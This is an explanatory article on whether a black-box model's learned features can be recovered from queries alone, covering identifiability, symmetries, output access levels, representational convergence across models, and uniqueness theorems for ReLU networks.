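# Can a black-box model's learned features be recovered from its inputs and outputs?

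## What would it mean to recover a model's features from its behaviour?

A machine-learning model is a black box to anyone who can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Most users of commercial AI systems are in this position. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators who check models for dangerous abilities often get little more than queries, where a query is one input and the output it returns. Researchers who can see the weights and activations describe what they find there in terms of features, which are roughly the things a model has learned to pick out, such as negation or sentiment. Whether an outsider can recover those features from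 queries alone depends on what "feature" means, what the outputs include, and what one assumes about the model.

The most an outsider could hope for is a complete table of the model's output for every possible input. eggsyntax (2023), a pseudonymous online writer, considered such a table in a set of working notes. If the model does not change as it answers, the table fully describes what the model does, and filling it in would not require looking inside the model. In practice, nobody could fill it in, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word-pieces that a language model reads), there are about 10^47 possible inputs of just ten tokens. But if someone did have the table, would they know what features the model has learned?

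eggsyntax doubted it. It was not obvious how to break inputs and outputs down into what the model had actually learned, and "maybe we can only pick a set of assumed features" and work out how much each one matters. The same notes also contain the opposite hunch, that clustering or principal component analysis might get somewhere, with no account of how. eggsyntax offered no proof or experiment for either.

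### Three meanings of "feature"

Imagine a small neural network that labels film reviews positive or negative. Someone who says that it has learned a feature for praise could mean any of these:

- A unit, that is, a single artificial neuron. One particular neuron has a high activation whenever the review contains words of praise.
- A direction, that is, a line in the space of internal activations. No single neuron tracks praise, but a weighted sum of many neurons does.
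- An input property, that is, something about the review on which the output depends. Put in a word of praise and the output moves towards "positive", whatever happens inside.

Published definitions of a feature differ. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature as a subspace of the model's representation (the vector of activations that an input produces) and treat whether it means anything to a human as a separate, empirical question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition, requiring a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts some concept and is also causally relevant to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the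 input that the activations encode, so its definition concerns both the input and the model's internals. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers three working definitions without settling on one. The simplest counts any function of the input as a feature, but this is far too broad, since the features that researchers observe look like basic abstractions that form again in one model after another. Another defines a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, which makes it a fact about a network that may not exist.

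Even for input properties, where the complete table looks most promising, it doesn't settle which ones the model has learned. For example, a smaller version of the classifier might accept only four phrases, labelling "good" and "not bad" positive and "bad" and "not good" negative. Three explanations fit every row of its table. The model may have learned two properties, whether the adjective is one of praise and whether "not" precedes it, and answer "positive" when exactly one of them holds. It may have learned a single property, whether the phrase is favourable. Or it may have memorised the four phrases.

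The table shows from the outside that the output depends on negation, since adding "not" flips the label for either adjective. Whether the model represents negation separately depends on its internal units or directions, which can differ between networks with the same outputs. Even a complete list of a network's units might not be a list of concepts, because single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues describe.

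### Symmetry and identifiability

A symmetry is a change to a model's internals that leaves every output the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines it formally as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every input x, where θ is the model's parameters and g is the change. The standard example, listed in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), is reordering neurons. Swapping two hidden neurons of the review classifier, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes no output. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. So no query can show which neuron is number seven, though queries might still show that some neuron with certain connections exists.

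Something is identifiable when the available observations determine it uniquely, apart from stated symmetries. Some parts of a network have more symmetries than others. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the layers read from and write to a running sum called the residual stream. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation there singles out individual axes, so one can rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and keep the same computation. A single axis of the residual stream therefore can't be recovered from outputs. In the hidden layers of the transformer's feed-forward blocks, however, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. An arbitrary rotation would break the computation, so individual neurons are at least candidates for recovery.

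Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, treats a model f as a part h that turns the input into a representation, followed by a part c that turns the representation into an output. A property of h is identifiable from f exactly when every admissible pair (h, c) that yields the same f shares that property. What can be identified therefore depends largely on which pairs are admissible. If any pair is allowed, one can always add a number to the representation that c ignores, so few interesting properties are identifiable. If the outsider knows the architecture, or may assume that the network has no idle parts, fewer pairs are admissible and more properties become identifiable. Any positive result about recovery depends on some assumption of this kind.

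Researchers also use "identifiable" in a related sense. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls a representation statistically identifiable if training the same kind of model again produces the same representation, up to some simple transformation. That would help an outsider who could repeat the training, but does not by itself help one who can only query the finished model.

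The features an outsider can identify also depend on which queries they have made. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. If every positive review in a sample is about comedies and every negative one is about horror films, no analysis of that sample can separate sentiment from topic. The complete table doesn't have this problem because it includes positive reviews of horror films, but real investigations work with samples.

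### What comes back from a query

Outputs come in several grades of detail:

- The label only. The classifier returns "positive".
- Probabilities. It returns 0.88 for positive and 0.12 for negative.
- Logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. It returns 3 and 1.
- Gradients with respect to the input. It also returns, for each number in the input, how fast the output would change if that number rose slightly.

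Converting logits to probabilities loses information, and so does reducing probabilities to a label. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as 3 and 1, because the conversion cancels any constant added to every logit. Logits of 1.1 and 1 give a probability of only 0.52 for positive, but the label is still positive, so someone who sees only labels cannot tell a confident prediction from a near tie.

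Terms like "black box" and "grey box" do not reliably match these grades, so it is safer to name the output a model returns. In *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), a strict black box returns the full set of probabilities, and access to logits makes the box grey. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a black box returns only the output itself, and access to even one probability makes it grey. Charnock and colleagues class both log-probabilities and some hidden activations as grey-box access.

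Commercial language models now tend to return little information beyond text. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* allows developers to request log-probabilities for at most the 20 likeliest tokens at each position. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they can do so only with the model's reasoning switched off, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can't be switched off, so its users get only text. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to requests in OpenAI's format, marks the log-probability field as ignored. Other hosts give more access to log-probabilities, with varying limits on the number of tokens. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, points out that five tokens can be too few for this comparison because the two models' lists may hardly overlap.

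Gradients add nothing to a complete table of inputs and outputs when the function is smooth and its inputs are continuous, although eggsyntax wavered on whether they do. The gradient's entry for input number i is the limit of [f(x + εe_i) − f(x)]/ε as ε approaches 0, where e_i is a unit step along that input, and the table already contains both values of f. This requires the table to record the same output whose gradient is taken. Class labels, for example, are constant almost everywhere and change only at the boundaries between classes, so a table of labels shows at most which way a boundary faces, not how steep the logits are.

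For text, the argument fails at a different step, because the inputs are not continuous. A language model first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. A gradient with respect to that vector describes how the output would change if the vector changed slightly. No typed input produces these nearby vectors, so the table doesn't cover them. Gradients therefore carry extra information about a language model, but getting them requires access to part of its internals.

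When queries are limited, gradients help a great deal, even for smooth functions. Suppose the model is linear, f(x) = w·x, with d inputs. Its gradient at any point is w, so a single gradient query reveals the entire model, as *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) explains. Ordinary queries each return one number, so recovering w takes d of them, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. For a class of small neural networks, the same paper finds that gradients reduce the number of queries by roughly a factor of d.

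### What would one cluster?

Clustering sorts items into unnamed groups whose members are closer to one another than to items outside the group, using a distance measure the analyst chooses. Principal component analysis (PCA) centres the data at zero, then finds the direction along which the points spread most, the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Singular value decomposition (SVD) factorises a table of numbers and produces a list of singular values. The number of singular values above zero is the number of independent directions the rows occupy. For example, the rows (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) have two columns but lie on one line, so one singular value is about 8.4 and the other is zero. PCA is equivalent to SVD on centred data.

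These methods have found learned features before. *Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* describes a 1990 experiment in which Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words, then clustered its activations. Nouns and verbs fell into separate clusters. The nouns split further into animate and inanimate, and the verbs split by whether they needed an object. Nobody had shown the network these categories. But Elman clustered activations, which an outsider does not have, so eggsyntax's hunch depends on these methods working with other data.

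Clustering the inputs would not recover a model's features, because the clusters would be the same for any model, trained or untrained. Film reviews, for example, might cluster by genre or length. Outputs depend on the model, but the review classifier's two probabilities always sum to one, so they vary along only one direction. A cluster of confident negatives will therefore mix reviews that call a film dull with reviews that call it offensive. The outputs of a language model that returns scores for tens of thousands of tokens can contain far more structure.

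A gradient has one entry per input, so a collection of gradients can show which combinations of inputs change the output. For the linear model above, every gradient equals w. SVD of the stacked gradients recovers the direction of w, but PCA finds no direction because it first subtracts the average gradient, which is also w, leaving only zeros.

One could also ask the model how similar pairs of items are and cluster the items by its answers. The resulting groups reflect those answers and may have no simple relation to the model's units. Or one could train a surrogate, a second model that imitates the black box, and analyse the surrogate's weights and activations in full. This would identify the surrogate's features, but one would need a further argument to show that the original model shares them.

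### Discovery and testing

eggsyntax's worry comes down to a contrast between two activities. Feature discovery derives features from data about the model without naming them beforehand. Feature testing starts from features that someone has chosen and measures how the output depends on them. Most of the established tools that eggsyntax listed, LIME and Shapley values among them, do the testing: they score parts of the input that somebody has already marked out.

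Testing can measure quite precisely how a system depends on the inputs an investigator chooses to vary. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a system that reports a quantity from three inputs: how far an object moves across the picture, the scale of the picture, and the frame rate. Suppose the report is proportional to a product of powers of these inputs, with exponents θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. An exponent of zero means that the system ignores that input. Multiplying the inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃ changes the logarithm of the report by θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃, so one perturbation gives one equation for three unknowns. If doubling the distance and the frame rate together quadruples the report, the system may use both inputs, or it may depend on the square of one and ignore the other. Three independent perturbations, such as changing each input separately, determine all the exponents.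 But because the investigator chose the three inputs, these tests can miss others. If the system also uses the shadows in the picture, changing the distance, scale and frame rate will not reveal it, however many changes are made.

Discovery could in principle find the shadows. Barez and colleagues, writing about methods that use the internals, suggest that discovery may serve safety work better because the failures that matter most may be ones nobody has thought to list. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* works from behaviour alone. It has a language model read pieces of another model's transcripts and propose 10 to 20 notable aspects of each. The results still need to be verified, because a cluster may result from the choice of distance measure, and a proposed aspect may have no influence on the model's behaviour. So discovery tends to end in testing. Someone names what the group seems to share,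 writes new inputs that differ only in that respect, and checks whether the output changes.

The line between testing for chosen properties and discovering unsuspected ones is not sharp. An investigator might search ten thousand candidate properties for the handful that best reproduces the model's outputs. This is still testing a chosen list, but it may well find a property that nobody suspected. The search cannot find a property that isn't on the list, and the only hint that one is missing would be outputs that the selected properties fail to predict.

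## Can models behave identically and use different features?

Yes, and two very small networks are enough to show it. Each takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns their sum:

- Network A has hidden values (x₁, x₂) and adds them.
- Network B has hidden values (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) and outputs the first.

For the input (3, 1), A's hidden values are 3 and 1, B's are 4 and 2, and both networks return 4. Their outputs also match on every other input, so no set of queries can distinguish them. Yet B lacks A's unit that tracks x₁ alone and has a unit for the difference between the inputs, which does not affect its output.

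Invertible matrices give a general way to make such pairs. Let W₁ be the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the matrix of weights out of it, so that the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden values from W₁x to QW₁x. The output stays the same because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. Applying this to network A, with (1, 1) and (1, −1) as the rows of Q, gives network B.

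The recipe works for every invertible Q only because these networks are linear. With ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, most choices of Q change the network's output. One can still preserve the output by reordering the units, or by multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For some ReLU networks, mathematicians have proved that few other changes to the weights preserve the output.

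How different A and B are depends on what "feature" means. Their individual units differ, but their directions carry the same information, since anything that can be computed as a weighted sum of A's hidden units can also be computed as a weighted sum of B's. The distances between inputs in B's hidden layer are √2 times those in A's, because B's layer is a mirrored, enlarged copy of A's.

Other choices of Q change the distances as well. Suppose network C has hidden values x₁ + x₂ and (x₁ − x₂)/10, and outputs the first. In A's hidden layer, the input (3, 1) is closer to (4, 2), at a distance of 1.41, than to (1, 3), at 2.83. In C's hidden layer, it is closer to (1, 3), at 0.4, than to (4, 2), at 2. Clustering inputs by their hidden values could therefore produce different groups for A and C, even though the networks have identical outputs.

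### Functional and representational similarity

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, distinguish two meanings of similarity between models. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer. They are representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input. Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task whose answer the input determines, but functional similarity for a task does not guarantee representational similarity.

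Another network, D, has a single hidden value, x₁ + x₂. D's hidden layer is as good as A's for adding, but it loses information about the input that A keeps. For example, a hidden value of 4 in D could have come from (3, 1) or (2, 2).

By these definitions, A, B and C are all representationally similar, because one can always undo Q. They differ only if we restrict the translations allowed between them. Rotation, reflection and rescaling can match A to B but not to C, while arbitrary linear maps can match all three. A claim that two models "have the same representation" is therefore incomplete unless we specify which translations are allowed.

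Researchers often test functional similarity by stitching, which means feeding one model's activations through a small trained adapter into the later layers of another model and checking whether the combination still performs well. Almudévar and Ortega show that the test must work in both directions, because a representation with more information can replace one with less, but not the reverse. Someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs cannot run this test, because it requires the activations.

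These definitions concern what an ideal output layer could extract, which may differ from what a given network outputs. For example, a network with A's hidden layer that subtracts instead of adding has the same representation as A but behaves differently.

### How free is the hidden layer?

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answered this exactly for two-layer linear networks whose hidden layer is wide enough not to be a bottleneck. They considered all the weights that fit the training data as well as possible and picked out four classes, some of which overlap:

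- General linear solutions are all of them.
- Least-squares solutions also make the overall map W₂W₁ as small as possible, measured by the sum of its squared entries.
- Minimum representation-norm solutions have the smallest possible sum of squared hidden activations and squared output weights.
- Minimum weight-norm solutions have the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

General solutions can disagree on inputs unlike the training data, but least-squares solutions all give the same output for every input. Their hidden layers can still be almost anything. Braun and colleagues took a task in which a network must place items in a hierarchy, and found weights that solve it while the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. They call such representations task-agnostic, because how similar two inputs look in the hidden layer depends on an arbitrary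 choice of weights.

In the two minimum-norm classes, the training data determine the hidden representation up to rotation and reflection, so each class has only one table of similarities between inputs. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific.

For the adding networks, A's squared weights sum to 4 and B's to 5. The smallest possible total is 2√2, about 2.83, which D reaches after suitable rescaling because it keeps only the sum of its inputs. If an outsider knew that a linear black box had the smallest possible total, they could work out from its answers how similar its hidden layer makes any two inputs. They still could not identify its units, because any rotation of the hidden layer would remain possible. They also could not confirm from the answers that the total was minimal, since A and B give the same answers as D with larger totals.

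Braun and colleagues examined three factors that might push a network towards a task-specific representation: performance on new data, robustness to noise in the inputs, and robustness to noise in the weights. The first two depend only on the map W₂W₁, so networks that share the map do equally well on them whatever their hidden layers look like. Only robustness to noise in the weights favours a task-specific representation. Under suitably scaled noise, the minimum representation-norm solutions are the only ones that minimise the expected error.

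A network that returns its input through one hidden unit shows why weight noise is different. If both of its weights are 1, adding 0.1 to the second changes the output by 10%. If the weights are 10 and 0.1, the same addition doubles the output. An outsider can add noise to a model's inputs but not to its weights, so queries cannot measure robustness to weight noise, which is the kind that would reveal something about the representation.

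Nonlinear networks have some of the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until the hidden representations of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted label stayed the same for every training image, although the scores behind the labels could change. They also made changes that preserve every output exactly, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding units with no outgoing weight. These changes alone produced a table of similarities between hidden representations that no longer reflected the task.

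### Two networks that draw the same skull

Braun and colleagues built their elephants on purpose, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that arose from two different search processes. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces one image, which is a complete record of its behaviour on the pixel grid.

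The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users chose their favourites from 15 images at a time and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that generated them. Nobody set a target, and one line of descent produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into a conventional layered one that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull at 256 by 256 pixels using gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error.

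They call the two skulls "effectively identical", and support this with the images and a training curve rather than a stated error. The match is therefore approximate and covers 65,536 points of a continuous space, so the skulls are a less strict example than A and B. This could matter in theory, because close but unequal outputs can allow differences in representation that exact equality would exclude, but an outsider in practice also has only a finite sample and rounded outputs.

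Each hidden unit is also a function of the pixel coordinates, so its activations can be drawn as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry is present from the early layers onward, and distinct units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The units of the gradient-trained network form an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of representation "unified factored" and the second "fractured entangled".

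The networks also respond differently to changes in their weights. Varying one weight in the evolved network changes the height of the skull's mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, varying a weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples they print to show both networks at their best, and published the full set. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. Varying one weight in the evolved apple network only swings the stem.

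This result calls for caution because each network draws only a single image. The gradient-trained network received every pixel of its image as training data, so learning that skulls are symmetric would have helped it little. Kumar and colleagues accept that this is a toy domain and that training on many skulls might produce a more unified representation. The architecture is also unusual, mixing sines, Gaussians and other activation functions within a layer, but Kumar and colleagues again found disorderly units when they repeated the training with ordinary ReLU networks.

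The trained network might look disorganised only because its representation is rotated, as B might look to someone expecting A. To check, the researchers applied principal component analysis to its activations, which then looked slightly more organised but nothing like the evolved network's. Changing the weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any set of axes, also produced distortions. These results don't exclude every possible rotation, as the researchers acknowledge, but they make this explanation unlikely.

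The skulls are good evidence that ordinary training can produce a very different representation behind nearly the same behaviour, but weak evidence about how often this happens in large models. For large models, Kumar and colleagues had to rely on behaviour. In their trials, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three but failed every time on chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it lacked a single procedure for adding. GPT-4 answers both correctly, but Kumar and colleagues point out that this does not show whether it has one general procedure or separate procedures that now cover more cases.

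*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, shows that gradient descent does not inevitably produce this disorder. The researchers trained a second network to compress the first network's activation patterns, and penalised the first for patterns that the second could not reconstruct. Networks trained with and without this penalty drew nearly identical butterflies, but the penalised network's units were visibly more regular. An outsider who saw only the two butterflies would not know which network had been penalised. When added to weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the new penalty also let a small language-model-style network generalise on division modulo 97 in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps.

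### Do separately trained models end up alike?

The best reply to all these examples is that training does not pick solutions at random. A network with an elephant in its hidden layer is possible, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent tends to favour certain solutions, and their digit network had a task-specific representation when they trained it from small initial weights. If separately trained models reliably end up with similar representations, an outsider could study a model with public weights and expect the black box to resemble it.

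Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made the best-known case for convergence. They proposed that as models grow more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models differ in design or in whether they learn from images or text. They gave three reasons:

- Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few.
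- Larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one.
- Deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly.

One study measured agreement between two models by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both models' representations and calculating the share that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models when the language model read captions and the vision model saw the matching pictures. But the agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16, where 1 is perfect. With lists of ten neighbours, that is between one and two shared neighbours per input on average. Chance alone would give about 0.01 for a comparison of two layers on 1,024 pictures, so chance does not explain the agreement.

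Researchers have since disagreed about what these scores mean. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Representations with more dimensions score higher by chance on some measures, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which caption went with which picture, then rescaled the scores against it.

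The correction affected global measures most. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, and its correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

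Even neighbour agreement seems to be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested it on much larger collections of pictures and captions, and the overlap fell. In some of its examples, the vision model and the language model each find a better match in the larger collection, but no longer the same one. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute at least part of the fall to the test becoming stricter, because the ten nearest items in a huge collection are much closer than the ten nearest in a small one. Overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection.

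Shi and colleagues also question the correction for global measures, because rescaling the best score over all pairs of layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA still rose with language-model size after correction, so they regard global convergence as an open question. A second kind of global evidence is less independent of nearest-neighbour agreement than it looks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates shared relations between inputs from shared distances, and reports agreement on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared between vision and language models join an input to its nearest neighbour.

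Some of the similarity between models exists before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random, untrained weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, against 0.612 for trained models. A high score between two language models may therefore reflect their common architecture more than anything they have learned. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that convergence depends on architecture. Concepts from the same topic clustered together in three of the four models it tested, but true synonyms did so in only one. This pattern seems to reflect which words appear together in the training text more than a shared representation of meaning.

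*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) is less cautious, calling the case for convergence "already overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what models are converging to. The disagreement is partly about how much similarity counts as convergence. It is well supported that models roughly agree on which inputs belong together, but whether they agree on finer distances is disputed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even strong convergence would not show that models are recovering the structure of reality rather than the statistics of similar data.

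### From an open model to a black box

If several open language models all represent negation along a direction, it is reasonable to guess that a closed model with much the same architecture and training data does too. An outsider can use that guess to decide which feature to look for and which queries to try first.

But the convergence studies mostly support guesses about which inputs a model treats as alike, and we can infer little about its units from those guesses. A and B have the same nearest neighbours for every input and would get a perfect CKA score, yet their units differ. Huh and colleagues do cite some evidence about units, the 2023 discovery of "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. That makes it plausible that another vision model has them too, but it doesn't provide a full list of that model's units.

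Guessing a black box's features from open models is also least reliable where an outsider might need it most. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and expect that special-purpose systems may rely on shortcuts of their own. If a developer has trained a model to react to a secret phrase, an outsider who studies open models without that training will find no reason there to suspect it. The outsider also can't check how closely the black box has converged with the open models, because neighbour overlap and CKA both require its activations.

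A proof that a black box uses particular features would have to rule out every other representation that gives the same outputs, and even strong agreement among other models does not do that. Knowing how the black box was trained could help. For a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input, Shi and colleagues prove that the training procedure determines whether distances between hidden representations agree from one run to the next, because it determines the matrix Q that the output layer undoes. Their tests confirmed the theory's main predictions in the simple models it covers, but several of those predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

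## Can a network's units be recovered from queries?

Networks A, B and C could give the same outputs from different hidden layers because their units were linear, so any invertible matrix could rearrange them. ReLU units can be rearranged in far fewer ways. If an outsider can assume that a black box is a ReLU network with a particular architecture (the number of layers, the number of units in each, and how they connect), its outputs are sometimes enough to determine every unit, apart from the units' order and a scale for each. Researchers have recovered small networks almost completely in this way. These results concern features in the sense of units, and most require numerical outputs far more precise than those a commercial language model returns.

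### Units appear as bends

A ReLU unit adds a constant called the bias to the weighted sum of its inputs, and turns the total into zero if it is negative. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 3)

Below 1, both units return zero and the graph of f is flat. Between 1 and 3, only one unit is active, and the slope is 1. Above 3, both are active, and the slope is 3. The graph therefore bends at 1 and 3, where the units switch on.

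An outsider can locate these bends from a few queries. Queries at 2 and 2.5 return 1 and 1.5, so the slope there is 1. Queries at 4 and 5 return 5 and 8, so the slope there is 3. The lines through these pairs of points, y = x − 1 and y = 3x − 7, cross at (3, 2). A query at 3 returns 2, as expected if that is the only bend between 2.5 and 4.

An outsider cannot learn everything about a unit from its bend. If a unit computes ReLU(wx + b) and the output layer multiplies the result by a, the bend is at −b/w and the slope changes there by a|w|. These two measurements are not enough to determine the three unknowns w, b and a. For example, ReLU(2x − 2)/2 equals ReLU(x − 1) for every x, so the outsider cannot determine from queries whether the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are 1 and 1 or 2 and ½.

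Because of this scaling symmetry, an outsider who has recovered all the units still can't tell which inputs the hidden layer places closest together, just as they couldn't tell from the outputs of networks A and C.

You also can't tell which way a unit faces from the size of the slope change. ReLU(1 − x) bends at 1 and changes the slope by 1, just as ReLU(x − 1) does, but it is active below 1 instead of above. In f, the flat stretch on the left shows which way the units face, because the slope there would not be zero if either faced the other way. In other networks, even the full set of outputs doesn't determine the direction. For example, ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3) equals ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(3 − x) + 2 for every x, where the final 2 is the output bias. Both units in the first network respond to large inputs and both in the second respond to small ones, but no query can distinguish the two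 networks. They match only because the slope changes, 1 and −1, cancel, and almost any small change to the weights would stop that.

### What the theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have asked since the early 1990s when a function determines the network that computes it. As Grillo and Montúfar recount in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), Sussmann showed in 1992 that different weights can produce the same function when a network with smooth, S-shaped activation functions has more units than it needs. He also gave conditions under which the smallest such network for a function is unique. In 1994 Fefferman studied deep networks with tanh activations, which are also S-shaped. He gave conditions under which a network's outputs determine its architecture and weights, up to reordering the units and flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together.

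ReLU networks are harder to analyse, partly because a ReLU unit returns zero for all negative inputs. Where a whole layer is inactive, earlier layers have no effect on the output. In 2020 Phuong and Lampert studied architectures whose layers have at least two units each and never get wider from input to output. They proved that each of these architectures has an open set of parameters (weights and biases) that the function determines up to reordering and scaling, if we exclude alternatives with special coincidences among their weights. In 2023 Grigsby and colleagues found similar open sets for architectures whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input.

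Grillo and Montúfar removed both restrictions on width. They proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of parameters that the function determines up to reordering and scaling. They also no longer had to ignore any alternatives within the architecture. Each hidden unit has one free scale, so the number of independent ways the function can vary is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output has 15 parameters and four hidden units, so its function can vary in 11 independent ways.

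A set of parameters is open if, for each of its members, every sufficiently small change to the weights stays inside the set. The theorem's conclusion therefore still holds when the weights of a network in the set change slightly. But an open set can be very small, like the set of numbers between 0.500 and 0.501 on the number line. Grillo and Montúfar prove that their open set exists by constructing networks in which the units of each layer switch on along nearly parallel boundaries. Their proof does not show that training produces such networks, or what share of trained networks the outputs determine.

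Open sets of parameters can also fail to be identifiable. For example, a unit in the second hidden layer whose weights and bias are all negative is never active, because its inputs come from ReLU units and are never below zero. Its weights can therefore change slightly without affecting the output. Grillo and Montúfar show that open sets of unidentifiable parameters exist even among networks with no idle parts. They construct an open set of networks in which no version with fewer units computes the same function, yet the weights can still vary continuously, in ways that go beyond rescaling, without changing any output.

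Grillo and Montúfar's theorem assumes that the outsider knows the whole function, but knowing it on part of the input space can be enough. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give a condition under which two networks with the same architecture that agree exactly on that part have the same parameters, up to reordering and scaling. The networks therefore agree on every other input too.

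Near agreement guarantees much less. As Bona-Pellissier and colleagues note, earlier work found networks whose outputs get ever closer to zero everywhere while their weights grow without limit, however one rescales them. One can see how this happens with three units:

g(x) = 100 ReLU(x) − 200 ReLU(x − 0.0001) + 100 ReLU(x − 0.0002)

This function is zero except for a spike 0.01 high and 0.0002 wide. An outsider who queried it at intervals of 0.001 would get only zeros and miss all three units. The two skull networks could likewise have such different units without contradicting any uniqueness theorem, because they matched only approximately and on a finite grid of pixels.

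### From one layer to many

A first-layer unit switches along a straight line when there are two inputs, and along a flat surface called a hyperplane when there are more. The equation of that line or hyperplane gives the unit's weights and bias up to a common factor.

The boundaries of units in later layers bend. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and a unit in the second layer computes ReLU(3h₁ + h₂ − 1). Where x₁ is negative, h₁ is zero, and the second-layer unit switches along the horizontal line x₂ = 1. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, it switches along the line x₂ = 1 − 3x₁. The boundary bends at x₁ = 0, where h₁ switches on. Its slope of −3 after the bend shows that the weight from h₁ is three times the weight from h₂.

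Rolnick and Körding (2019) generalized this observation in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. Except for a set of networks with zero volume in parameter space, a unit's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. So when two boundaries cross and one bends, the bending one belongs to the later layer, and when neither bends, the units are in the same layer. An outsider can therefore work out the architecture as well as the weights from the boundaries.

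The result mainly requires that every switch change the slope of the output and that the boundaries of every two connected units cross somewhere. Without a crossing, there is no bend from which to measure the weight between the two units. Grillo and Montúfar also point out that the argument does not determine which way the units in the last hidden layer face, as with ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3), and that it establishes uniqueness only among networks that meet the same conditions.

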